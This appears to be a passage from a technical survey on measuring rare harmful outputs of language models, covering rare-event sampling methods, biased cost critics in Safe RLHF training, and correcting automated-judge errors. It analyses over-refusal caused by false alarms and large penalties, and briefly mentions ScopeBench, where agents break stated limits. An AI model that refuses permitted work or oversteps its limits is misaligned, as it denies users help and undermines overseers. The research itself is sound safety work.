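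Yang and colleagues also tried a version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo with no learned twist. It sampled 20 two-token continuations of each partial response and used the surrogate's average value over them to decide which partial responses to copy. Over ten token events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-6}$, its average efficiency was 0.87 times that of counting. Repeated copying left most of the sample descended from a few high-scoring partial responses. The result shows that a plausible score can perform poorly when used as if it were ψ, but it is little evidence about a well-trained twist, which could look further than two tokens ahead.

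### Sampling by repeated rewriting

Dorman and colleagues adapt a method that physicists use to study rare paths through a system. It targets a tilted version of the policy that favours responses with a high score $g(x)$:

$$p_\lambda(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\lambda g(x)}}{Z(\lambda)},$$

where λ sets the strength of the tilt and $Z(\lambda)$ is an unknown constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A negative λ favours low scores. The sampler starts from an ordinary response, cuts it at a random point, and has the policy write a new ending. It accepts the new response $x'$ in place of the old one with probability

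$$\min\bigl(1,\;e^{\lambda[g(x')-g(x)]}\bigr).$$

After enough steps, responses appear in proportion to their probability under $p_\lambda$. This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each sample is made by modifying the previous one.

Dorman and colleagues run the sampler at several strengths and combine the results to recover the original distribution. If a share $\alpha_j$ of the samples comes from strength $\lambda_j$, each response gets the weight

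$$w(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_j \alpha_j\,e^{\lambda_j g(x)}/Z(\lambda_j)}.$$

The method estimates the unknown constants from the same samples, which works only if neighbouring strengths produce overlapping ranges of scores. The policy's probability $p(x)$ cancels from the formula, so the evaluator doesn't need token probabilities or the model's weights, as long as the model can continue a given prefix.

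They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a smaller version of the story-writing model that Liu and colleagues used, with two stand-ins for harm. One was a readability index that rises with the length of words and sentences, so a high value means a story too hard for children. The other was the story's log-probability. The rewriting method used about eight million rewriting steps and 200,000 ordinary stories. They compared it with counting over 4.2 million ordinary stories, which took a similar number of generated tokens. In the tails, the rewriting method estimated probability densities orders of magnitude lower than counting could, with much narrower relative confidence intervals.

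All the chains could have missed the same region, so the narrow intervals do not prove accuracy. Dorman and colleagues checked for this by comparing the full results with those from half as many steps. In parts of the tails, the change was about as large as the estimate itself, and they conclude that those values are probably right to within an order of magnitude. Chains with a strong tilt often got stuck on stories that repeated the same syllable over and over. Ordinary sampling could not verify the estimates in those parts of the tails because it produced few or no stories there.

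### The dispute over how far rewriting can reach

Yang and colleagues argue that this method fails for events with probability below about $10^{-5}$. They ran it on five single-token events with GPT-2 Small, using the token's average log-probability as the score. The method used 128,000 responses for each event, which by their accounting took 1.38 times as much compute as training an Iterative Unalignment proposal and drawing 128 samples from it.

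| Reference probability | Iterative Unalignment: share of samples with the event | Iterative Unalignment: estimate | Rewriting: share of samples with the event | Rewriting: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.2\times10^{-4}$ | 62% | $6.2\times10^{-4}$ | 0.10% | $6.0\times10^{-4}$ |
| $1.15\times10^{-5}$ | 17% | $7.5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.0067% | $7.4\times10^{-6}$ |
| $1.8\times10^{-6}$ | 31% | $2.4\times10^{-6}$ | 0 | 0 |
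| $1.2\times10^{-7}$ | 35% | $9.4\times10^{-8}$ | 0 | 0 |
| $1.4\times10^{-8}$ | 26% | $1.3\times10^{-8}$ | 0 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the zeros to rewriting, which they say makes local changes and struggles to find isolated kinds of response. A simpler explanation is that the sample was too small. For the first two events, the sampler made the token only 1.7 and 5.8 times as common as in ordinary responses. Even if it had made the third token 5.8 times as common, 128,000 responses would have contained it only about 1.3 times on average. For the last two, the expected number would have been below 0.1.

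The tilt was too weak. Yang and colleagues used strengths from 0.1 to 1.0 for every event. Even at 1.0, a response becomes only ten times as likely relative to others if the target token's typical probability in it is ten times as high. Dorman and colleagues warn that a weak tilt may not make up for the correlation between samples, and recommend choosing the strengths separately for each problem. The comparison shows that one fixed schedule with a modest budget fails below about $10^{-5}$. It does not show that a stronger tilt would also fail, although the sampler might have become stuck with one.

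The two groups also studied different kinds of events. A readability score changes gradually, so the sampler can approach an extreme value in small steps. A chosen token is either present or absent, with no intermediate values for the sampler to move through. For this reason, Dorman and colleagues advise against using a yes-or-no event as the score and suggest a smoother proxy that correlates with it. For harm, that proxy might be a count of words that tend to appear in unsafe text. Their method therefore depends on a good proxy as much as Iterative Unalignment depends on a good surrogate.

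### Rare outputs over a distribution of prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study rarity that comes entirely from the prompt. They draw prompts at random from a known distribution and estimate how often the single next token, under greedy decoding, is a chosen token that stands in for harm. Their models are small transformers with one, two or four layers.

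One of the two kinds of method tested, importance sampling, draws prompts from a distribution that makes the chosen token more likely and then reweights the results. One version changes the probability of each word in the prompt independently, and the other allows for interactions between words. The weights are less of a problem here than in text generation because the prompt distribution has an explicit formula.

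*Activation extrapolation* estimates the token's probability without finding a prompt that produces it. The simpler version measures the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score of any token on ordinary prompts. It fits a normal distribution to these gaps and uses the tail to estimate how often the gap reaches zero. The other version takes the model's final activations on $n$ prompts, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines each first part with each second part. With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial examples, enough to estimate probabilities far below one in 65,536. However, uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. If both tend to be extreme on the same few prompts, recombining them separates most of the extreme values from each other, and the estimate is too low.

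Wu and Hilton gave each method 65,536 runs of the model and tested tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They computed the reference rates from $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random prompts. A token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in that many prompts, so the rarest reference rates have a relative error of nearly 50%. Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

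Their scoring rule gives an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ the loss

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1.$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The rule is proper, which here means a forecaster who is unsure of $p$ gets the lowest expected loss by reporting its average value. The error measure that Yang and colleagues use is not proper in this sense, so the two could rank the same methods differently.

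This rule does not define a loss for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's output with a fitted curve before scoring it. The fit uses the reference probabilities, which an evaluator with a new problem would not have. The scores therefore measure how informative each method's output is after calibration, and they overstate the accuracy of the raw estimates.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation despite its lower accuracy, because it could work where searching for a dangerous prompt fails. It might also help in training, since lowering an estimate that needs no bad examples could reduce failures that nobody has found. Lowering an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding bad examples and training against them, which developers already do.

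### Assumptions, references and failures compared

| Method | What it needs | Reference rate | Events tested | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | Access to activations, and harmful responses for choosing the settings | 10,000 ordinary responses per query | Harmful requests, sycophancy and hallucination, labelled by automated judges | The steered model rarely produces some kinds of harm that the policy does |
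| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Access to weights, and a surrogate that covers the whole event | 512,000 to 1,024,000 ordinary responses, using exact token probabilities where possible | Stand-ins: chosen tokens and a profanity score | The surrogate misses some routes to the event, and training makes them rarer |
| Rewriting (Dorman and colleagues) | A model that can continue a prefix, and a score that changes gradually | 4.2 million ordinary responses per score, with few or none in the far tails | Stand-ins: readability and log-probability | The chain never reaches the event, or gets stuck on one kind of response |
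| Importance sampling over prompts (Wu and Hilton) | Gradients, and a formula for the prompt distribution | About 4.3 billion random prompts | Stand-in: a chosen next token | The search misses the prompts that matter |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Access to activations or token scores, and an assumption about their distribution | About 4.3 billion random prompts | Stand-in: a chosen next token | The real tail differs from the assumed one |

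When the first four methods fail, they usually underestimate the rate, because they count only events they have found. Activation extrapolation can be wrong in either direction, and drawing more samples does not correct a mistaken assumption about the tail.

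## Training experiments: what a biased cost critic does to a safety constraint

Underestimating a harm rate during training, unlike during evaluation, can change the model. This is because some training methods set a limit on harm and adjust the penalty for it based on an estimate of the harm.

### The multiplier in Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this approach to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to write responses that score highly on a reward model, which has learned from people's preferences. In Safe RLHF, people judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model $R$, and the harmfulness judgements train a cost model $C$. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward whose average cost stays within a limit $d$:

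$$\max\;\mathbb E[R(x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C=\mathbb E[C(x)]\le d.$$

These averages run over the training prompts as well as the responses, so μ in this section is also an average over prompts.

The method turns the limit into a penalty. The policy maximises $\mathbb E[R]-\lambda(J_C-d)$, where the *multiplier* $\lambda\ge0$ acts as a price on harm. The program keeps adjusting this price as the policy changes. The documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, gives the usual rule:

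$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\bigl(\lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d),\;0\bigr),$$

where η is a step size and $\hat J_C$ is the estimated average cost. The multiplier rises while the estimate exceeds $d$ and falls while it is lower, so training can settle at a positive multiplier only where the estimate equals $d$.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, collecting new human labels in each round. The share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on their evaluation prompts. They also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier.

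The effect of a biased critic depends on how $\hat J_C$ is computed. Safe RLHF and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that take images as input, both use a moving average of the cost model's scores for finished responses. Training uses the cost critic's predictions only to estimate which tokens raised or lowered the cost. In Safe RLHF, a biased cost model therefore biases the multiplier directly, but a biased critic does not.

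### When the multiplier follows a biased estimate

If the estimated cost is always a fraction $k$ of the true cost $\mu$, the multiplier stops rising when $k\mu$ equals the limit $d$, so training settles at a harm probability of $d/k$. With $d=10^{-4}$ and $k=0.2$, the trained model produces 500 harmful responses per million instead of 100. You could not see this in the training records, because the estimated cost would be exactly at the limit. If the estimate is always zero, the multiplier falls to zero and the constraint has no effect.

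Overestimation by a constant factor makes training too strict. With $k=5$ and a limit of $10^{-4}$, the model would settle at 20 harmful responses per million instead of 100. False alarms can be worse, because they may make the limit impossible to meet. If the estimator flags one harmless response in 1,000, the estimated cost cannot fall much below $10^{-3}$ while the model keeps writing such responses. The multiplier then rises until the model stops writing them, perhaps by refusing.

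In Safe RLHF, these biases would come from the cost model, whose mistakes are a form of label error. Other methods use the critic's prediction to enforce the limit. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) adds the cost so far to the critic's prediction of future cost. It then multiplies the reward by a weight that stays close to 1 until this total approaches the limit, reaches zero at the limit, and becomes steeply negative beyond it. Any bias in the critic therefore shifts the effective limit.

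Their critic also tends to underestimate costs by design. To prevent overestimates, they penalise the square of its predictions during training and cap those predictions at the limit. If the critic has a separate entry for each state and the penalty has strength ν, the best-fitting prediction is the target divided by $1+\nu$. Their training uses bootstrapping, so this shrinkage compounds at every step. With ν at 0.01, a cost 200 steps ahead would count for $1.01^{-200}$, or 14%, of its true value. Discounting future costs by 1% per step has almost the same effect. If the harm label arrived at the end of a 200-token response, either the penalty or the discount would let through about seven times as much harm as intended.

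### When the critic enters the gradient

Training changes the policy by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters changes the average cost fastest. With $s_{t-1}$ the prefix before token $x_t$, this gradient is

$$\nabla J_C=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t C(x)\,\nabla\log p(x_t\mid s_{t-1})\Bigr].$$

Subtracting a baseline from $C(x)$ can make the gradient less noisy. If the baseline is the critic's prediction before the token, $V(s)$, its average contribution is

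$$\sum_u p(u\mid s)\,V(s)\,\nabla\log p(u\mid s)=V(s)\,\nabla\sum_u p(u\mid s)=V(s)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

A critic used only as a baseline can therefore be wrong by any amount without biasing the gradient, although a bad baseline adds noise.

A bootstrapped gradient instead replaces the final cost with the critic's prediction after the token, $V(s,u)$. For a cost of 0 or 1, the correct value is $\psi(s,u)$, so the error in the gradient at prefix $s$ is

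$$\sum_u\nabla p(u\mid s)\,\bigl[V(s,u)-\psi(s,u)\bigr].$$

An error common to all tokens still cancels, but errors that differ between tokens do not. In the two-branch example, the critic predicts $10^{-3}$ after token B instead of $10^{-2}$, so the penalty on B is about a tenth as strong as it should be. If the critic ranked B below A, the penalty would have the wrong sign and would make B more common. This could realistically happen, since the critics tested on reasoning tasks got the direction of change right only about half the time.

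Safe RLHF uses a mixture of observed costs and predictions called generalised advantage estimation. With a mixing parameter κ, a response of $T$ tokens and a cost that arrives only at the end, the gradient at token $t$ uses

$$\hat A_t=\kappa^{T-t}\,C(x)+(1-\kappa)\sum_{j=t}^{T-1}\kappa^{\,j-t}\,V(s_j)-V(s_{t-1}).$$

The last term is a baseline and adds no bias. At $\kappa=1$ the sum disappears and the gradient is unbiased. At $\kappa=0.95$, a common setting, the observed cost has a weight of 7.7% for a token 50 places before the end and 0.0035% for one 200 places before it. The gradient for the opening words, which often determine whether the model complies, therefore comes almost entirely from the critic.

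The multiplier in Safe RLHF can compensate for some of this bias. If the critic makes every penalty ten times too weak, the measured cost stays above $d$ and the multiplier rises until the penalty is strong enough. Training takes longer but reaches the same harm rate. But a larger multiplier cannot correct the critic's relative errors. Suppose two different openings lead to harm, and the critic rates one as no riskier than a refusal. Raising the multiplier suppresses the other opening, along with any harmless responses that the critic wrongly flags. If the underrated opening alone causes more harm than $d$ allows, the multiplier keeps rising and the model becomes less helpful without meeting the limit.

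Developers can avoid this bias by training without a critic. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) sample two responses to each prompt and use each response's score as the baseline for the other. This keeps the gradient unbiased, but it gives every token in a response the same credit or blame.

### Why training finds underestimated responses

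Errors that average out to zero can still cause underestimation, because training favours responses with a low estimated cost. Let $c_i$ be the true cost of option $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ the critic's error, with an average of zero. Then

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\min_i\,(c_i+\epsilon_i)\Bigr]\le\min_i c_i.$$

To see why, take the option $j$ with the lowest true cost. The minimum on the left can never exceed $c_j+\epsilon_j$, which averages $c_j$.

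Suppose 100 possible responses have the same harm probability, and the critic's predictions are typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the lowest of the 100 predictions will typically be about 16 times too low. A policy that shifts towards the response with the lowest prediction becomes no safer, although its estimated cost falls sharply.

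Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, apply this inequality to cost critics. They point out that a rewarding action with an underestimated cost looks both useful and safe, so the policy chooses it more often. Bootstrapping then spreads the underestimate to earlier states.

### Underestimation measured in control tasks

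Gao and colleagues measured this bias in two existing methods by comparing the critics' predictions with the average cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) chooses each update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. PID Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier according to the size of the violation, how fast it is growing and its accumulated total. Both methods' critics consistently and substantially underestimated the cost during training.

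Their remedy, MICE, stores recently visited unsafe states and adds an extra cost to new states that resemble them. MICE raises this extra cost when the critic underestimates the observed costs and lowers it when the critic overestimates them. The main tests used four tasks in which a simulated robot must avoid hazards or stay inside a boundary, and four in which a simulated body must run without exceeding a speed limit. Gao and colleagues used six random seeds, and each run lasted ten million steps with a cost limit of 25 per episode.

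With MICE, the critic's bias was close to zero. Gao and colleagues' learning curves show fewer violations in the navigation tasks than with existing methods. In the speed-limit tasks, they report "zero constraint violations" throughout training, which means that the average cost stayed below 25, so unsafe steps could still occur.

Gao and colleagues also tested simpler corrections. Replacing MICE's extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 reduced the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This fits the gradient analysis, since a constant does not indicate which action is dangerous. Using the higher prediction of two separately trained critics reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, which they attribute to correlation between the critics. The experiments support their claim that underestimation causes violations, but do not isolate its effect. MICE's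 extra cost also counts towards the constraint, so it makes the limit stricter as well as making the critic more accurate.

These are all control tasks in which unsafe events are common. Over ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, an agent exactly at the limit would incur a total cost of about 250,000, ignoring discounting. If one in 10,000 episodes contained a harmful event, the same run would contain about one, and MICE's memory would be almost empty. Its correction could also reduce the extra cost when it should increase it. Most comparisons would be between a small positive prediction and an observed cost of zero, so the method would treat the prediction as too high.

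### A limit on average cost is not a limit on harm

The average cost equals the harm probability only if the cost is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for harmless ones. Safe RLHF's cost model instead returns a number that should be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Suppose harmful responses score 5 and harmless ones −5. Limiting the average cost to zero would allow half of all responses to be harmful. Holding the harm probability to $10^{-4}$ would require a limit of −4.999, and if harmless responses came to score just 0.001 lower, the permitted harm probability would roughly double. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but they limited the average instead because reinforcement learning could not easily enforce the stricter requirement.

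A cost model's zero point may also be arbitrary. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model partly on safe and unsafe labels, which make zero the boundary between the two. Chittepu and colleagues trained theirs only on comparisons between pairs of responses. Adding a constant to every score leaves those comparisons unchanged, so these data cannot determine which score separates safe from unsafe.

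Scores between 0 and 1 give a clearer bound. If every harmful response scores at least 0.5, the harm probability is at most twice the average score. But this bound is useful at low rates only if harmless responses score almost exactly zero. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) train a cost model on this scale in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, and one of their examples is a safe response that scores 0.05. If that were typical, the average could not come near $10^{-4}$.

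### Most batches contain no harm

With yes-or-no labels, the average cost is the fraction of responses that are harmful, but a single batch gives almost no information about that rate when harm is rare. Suppose the limit and the true harm probability are both $10^{-4}$. A batch of 512 responses then contains no harm with probability $(1-10^{-4})^{512}$, or about 95%. In those batches the estimated cost is zero and the multiplier falls slightly. In the others the estimate is at least 1/512, about 20 times the limit, and the multiplier rises much more. These changes balance on average because the harm probability equals the limit. Estimating the rate to within 10% takes about a million responses, or roughly 2,000 batches, and the policy changes during that time. A short moving average of the cost is therefore very noisy, while a long one mostly reflects earlier versions of the policy.

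The update rule in *Safe RLHF-V* could add a further delay. It changes the logarithm of the multiplier by an amount proportional to the multiplier itself:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\hat J_C-d),$$

where α is a step size. For small steps, the change in λ is proportional to $\lambda^2$. If a long run of harmless batches has reduced the multiplier to a tenth of its earlier value, it will initially respond to new harm a hundred times more slowly.

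The gradient is also less reliable, because in 95% of batches the only information about harm comes from the critic's predictions. The critic therefore has the most influence when harm is rare, which is also when it has had the fewest harmful examples to learn from.

### High-confidence constraints and the samples they need

Chittepu and colleagues allow for sampling error in two ways. During training, they use a pessimistic constraint,

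$$\hat J_C+K\,\hat S_C\le d,$$

where $\hat S_C$ is the standard deviation of the cost across responses and $K$ depends on the sample sizes and the chosen confidence. They then test the finished model on held-out prompts, 4,000 of them in the main experiments. The method returns the model only if a 90% upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found".

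They repeated the procedure 30 times with a small Qwen model, and every model met the limit on a large held-out set. With 95% confidence, this bounds the failure rate at 9.5%, just below the promised maximum of 10%. They also ran one trial at each of five limits with a Llama model. Models trained with Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest limits, while those trained with the new method met all five.

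The guarantee covers the cost model's average score on prompts like those in the test. The same test would not work on yes-or-no labels with a limit of $10^{-4}$. Its confidence bound comes from Student's t-test, which estimates uncertainty from the variation in the sample. If none of the 4,000 responses is harmful, the sample has no variation, so the upper bound is zero and the model passes. A model with twice the permitted harm probability would produce such a sample 45% of the time, so the test would wrongly pass it far more often than the 10% that the guarantee allows. The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is badly wrong when the expected number of harmful responses is below one.

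Chittepu and colleagues suggest an alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded cost. It adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the average of $n$ yes-or-no labels, where δ is the permitted failure rate. This bound is valid, but for rare events it needs far more responses than an exact calculation from the binomial distribution.

| Test of a $10^{-4}$ limit at 90% confidence | Responses needed |
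|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, no harm observed | 115 million |
| Exact binomial bound, no harm observed | 23,000 |
| Exact binomial bound, with a 90% chance of passing a model at half the limit | about 200,000 |

The second row gives the minimum number of responses needed for any model to pass. With 23,000 responses, a model with half the permitted harm probability would fail about two times in three. The sampling methods in earlier sections might reduce the number of responses needed, but only with a confidence bound that stays valid when the importance weights are very uneven.

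The pessimistic constraint would also become extremely strict. For yes-or-no labels, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt\mu$ when harm is rare. With the published settings and a batch of 128 responses, $K$ is about 0.5, so the constraint becomes $\mu+0.5\sqrt\mu\le10^{-4}$. Meeting it would require a harm probability of about $4\times10^{-8}$, or 1/2,500 of the limit.

### Critic-guided decoding

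A critic can also help enforce a limit while the model writes, without retraining. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give each response a safety budget, deduct costs from it as the response grows, and apply an infinite penalty if it runs out. They prove that an optimal policy for this problem stays within the budget with probability one, provided that its expected penalised cost is finite. Even a tiny chance of an infinite penalty would make that expected cost infinite.

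This guarantee can fail when the critic makes errors, because the theorem applies only to an exactly optimal policy. The practical program, InferenceGuard, samples blocks of text from the original model and keeps the continuations with the best scores. Its critic learns from five sampled responses per prompt and predicts whether the finished response will stay within the budget. The program heavily penalises a continuation when the predicted chance of staying within the budget is 50% or less. Even with an exact critic, it would therefore accept a continuation with a 40% chance of exceeding the budget.

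The program checks the actual cost of finished responses and prefers those within the budget. This catches many of the critic's mistakes, but it can't help if the search has already discarded every safe continuation. With Alpaca-7B, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget, and with Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, all of them did. The test set has about 3,400 examples, so at one response each, a perfect result can only bound the failure rate at about $9\times10^{-4}$. The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so the reported rates cannot reveal its errors.

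Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a multiplier instead of a budget. They sample responses to a small set of calibration prompts, find the multiplier that would bring the average cost to the limit, and score new responses by reward minus the multiplier times cost. They say the multiplier keeps this meaning when the program chooses among complete responses, but is only a heuristic when it guides individual tokens. When harm is rare, the calibration sample may contain no harmful responses. With yes-or-no labels, the limit then appears to be met already, and the calculated multiplier is zero.

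### Fixed penalties and over-refusal

Pandit and colleagues replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb E[R(x)]-\lambda\max(J_C-d,\,0).$$

If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, breaking the limit can gain at most $R_{\max}$ in average reward, so the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$. Pandit and colleagues prove a bound of this form. With a maximum reward of 1, the bound guarantees an excess of at most $10^{-4}$ only if λ is at least 10,000. They trained their models with a moderate λ chosen by experiment, so the bound does not guarantee a low rate of harm for those models.

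Large penalties also magnify the effect of false alarms. With a λ of 10,000, whenever the average was above the limit, the penalty for a harmless answer that scores 0.05 would exceed the penalty for a refusal that scores zero by 500 times the maximum reward. Training would therefore strongly favour the refusal.

Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model often flagged safe responses as harmful. They collected responses to 1,000 prompts from their own trained model, and human reviewers confirmed at least 842 as safe. The cost model accepted only 217 of the safe responses, so it rejected at least 74% of them. In a separate example, it gave a high harm score to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues attribute these errors to the cost model's sensitivity to alarming words and to the use of pairwise comparisons, which can raise a safe response's cost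 just because another response was safer.

The rejection rate is surprisingly high, given that Dai and colleagues reported at least 84% accuracy in classifying responses as safe or unsafe on their own test data. Different prompts or labelling rules may explain part of the gap. But even a much lower false-alarm rate would still be far above a limit of $10^{-4}$.

The paper's own cost model learns directly from safe and unsafe labels. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the resulting policy beat Safe RLHF by 602 to 503 on helpfulness and by 677 to 455 on harmlessness, with the rest tied. The two methods differ in both the cost model and the penalty, so the comparison does not show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

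### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured the whole process for a rare harm in a language model, from the critic's bias, through its effect on the multiplier and the gradient, to the trained model's harm probability. Gao and colleagues come closest, but they studied control tasks in which violations were frequent. The language-model studies did not measure how the critic's bias affected the final harm rate, and the failure rates they could measure were mostly a few per cent or more.

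A controlled test seems feasible with a harmless stand-in, such as a token that the model rarely writes. Yang and colleagues' reference method, which adds up the token's exact probability at each step, could measure its rate from thousands of ordinary responses instead of millions. Researchers could set a limit of $10^{-4}$ and multiply the critic's predictions by 0.2. The analysis above predicts about 500 occurrences per million responses if these scaled predictions are used to update the multiplier, and about 100 if they are used only to compute the gradient while the multiplier follows the measured rate.

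## Comparing automated judges with human labels: the error that better sampling cannot remove

All the estimators so far treat the judge's label as correct. In this section, $\mu$ is the probability that careful human review would find a response harmful, and $\mu_J$ is the probability that the judge flags it. These differ when the judge makes mistakes, and drawing more responses does not reduce the difference.

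### What the estimators converge to

The judge's *sensitivity* $r$ is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its *false positive rate* $f$ is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Both are averages over the responses the policy writes, so they can change when the policy or the prompt changes. Let $J(x)=1$ when the judge flags response $x$. For any proposal that can produce every flagged response, importance sampling gives on average

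$$\sum_x p(x)\,J(x)=\mu_J=r\mu+f(1-\mu).$$

Counting, splitting and doubly robust estimates converge to the same value because they all estimate the average of the labels used. A critic trained on the judge's labels also learns to predict $\mu_J$, so a plug-in estimate contains both the judge's error and the critic's.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this formula at Pinterest, where they measure the share of views that go to content violating a policy. The relative error is

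$$\frac{\mu_J-\mu}{\mu}=\frac{f}{\mu}-(1-r+f).$$

Missed harmful outputs can lower the estimate by at most 100%, but the relative error from false positives grows without limit as the true rate μ falls. In one example, the true rate is 0.1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The estimated rate is then $0.9\times0.001+0.001\times0.999$, or about 0.19%, and just over half of the outputs the judge flags are harmless. With the same judge and a true rate of $10^{-5}$, the estimate is 0.101%, about 100 times the true rate, and 99% of flagged outputs are harmless.

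Better sampling can hide this error. The zero-variance proposal for this judge would give an estimate of 0.101% from a single response, with no sign of uncertainty. But 99 of every 100 responses drawn from it would be harmless, so reading a few dozen would reveal the error.

False positives matter less for an upper bound. Since $\mu_J$ is at least $r\mu$, the true rate is at most $\mu_J/r$, whatever the false positive rate $f$. A very low flagged rate also shows that the judge rarely flags harmless responses in that sample, because $f$ cannot exceed $\mu_J/(1-\mu)$. The estimate of $1.3\times10^{-7}$ for the question about xenophobic attitudes, if accurate, means that the judge almost never flagged a harmless answer to that question. A false positive rate measured on difficult borderline cases can therefore greatly overstate the rate for a model that mostly gives plain refusals.

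### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If $r$ and $f$ are known, the formula for $\mu_J$ can be solved for μ:

$$\mu=\frac{\mu_J-f}{r-f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the first example, it gives $(0.0019-0.001)/0.899$, or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

In practice, people have to label some outputs to estimate $r$ and $f$. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how the uncertainty in those estimates affects the result. Suppose people label $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful outputs, and the judge labels so many others that $\mu_J$ is known exactly. The squared relative error is then about

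$$\frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{(1-\mu)^2f(1-f)}{\mu^2m_0}+\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1}\right].$$

The first term contains $1/\mu^2$, so a tenfold drop in the harm probability requires a hundred times as many labelled harmless outputs. The table applies the formula to the judge with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate. The fourth column is calculated for a 10% error from $f$ alone, and the last column gives the number of random outputs that people would have to label to reach a 10% error without a judge.

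| True rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of flags that are false | Harmless outputs people must label to correct it | Outputs people must label without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 10% | 1,200 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 53% | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.109% | 92% | 12 million | 1 million |
| 0.001% | 0.101% | 99% | 1.2 billion | 10 million |

When the true rate is 0.1% or lower, correcting this judge's errors takes more human labels than not using the judge at all. Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when a judge is worth using, and this one meets it only if the true rate is above about 0.14%.

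A better judge would help, but people would have to show that it is better. If the true rate is $10^{-5}$, keeping false positives below a tenth of that rate requires $f$ to be below $10^{-6}$. By the rule of three, confirming this would require the judge to flag none of about three million outputs that humans had checked and found harmless.

Estimating sensitivity takes far fewer labels. In this approximation, about a dozen harmful outputs would limit sensitivity's contribution to the error to 10%, however rare harm is. But if the rate of harm is $10^{-5}$, finding a dozen would take about 1.2 million random responses.

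Lee and colleagues also give a shortcut for dividing a labelling budget between harmful and harmless outputs, which uses the judge's reported rate instead of the true rate. The shortcut gives a poor split when most flags are false. For the example judge at $10^{-5}$, it gives about 99 harmless outputs for every harmful one, but the best ratio under the variance formula above is about 10,500 to one.

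Their experiments show that the correction works when both outcomes are common. They simulated a judge that correctly classified 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 judged and 200 human-labelled answers. Over 10,000 repetitions, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw scores almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy. They then estimated the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The corrected intervals again had good coverage, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they tested on this benchmark was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone.

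### Calibrating on one set of outputs and correcting another

The correction remains valid when the labelled set contains a different share of harmful outputs from the set under evaluation, as long as $r$ and $f$ are the same in both. Developers can therefore deliberately collect extra harmful examples for the labelled set. However, a labelled set full of borderline cases may have a much higher false positive rate than ordinary traffic.

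In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) measured how large this difference can be. They gave eight models 30 security tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking its stated limits. An automatic check proved some violations, and a language model judged the runs the check could not settle. The judge's false positive rate was 34.6% on 100 earlier runs labelled by five people, but 9.5% in a new audit of 100 runs from the main experiment.

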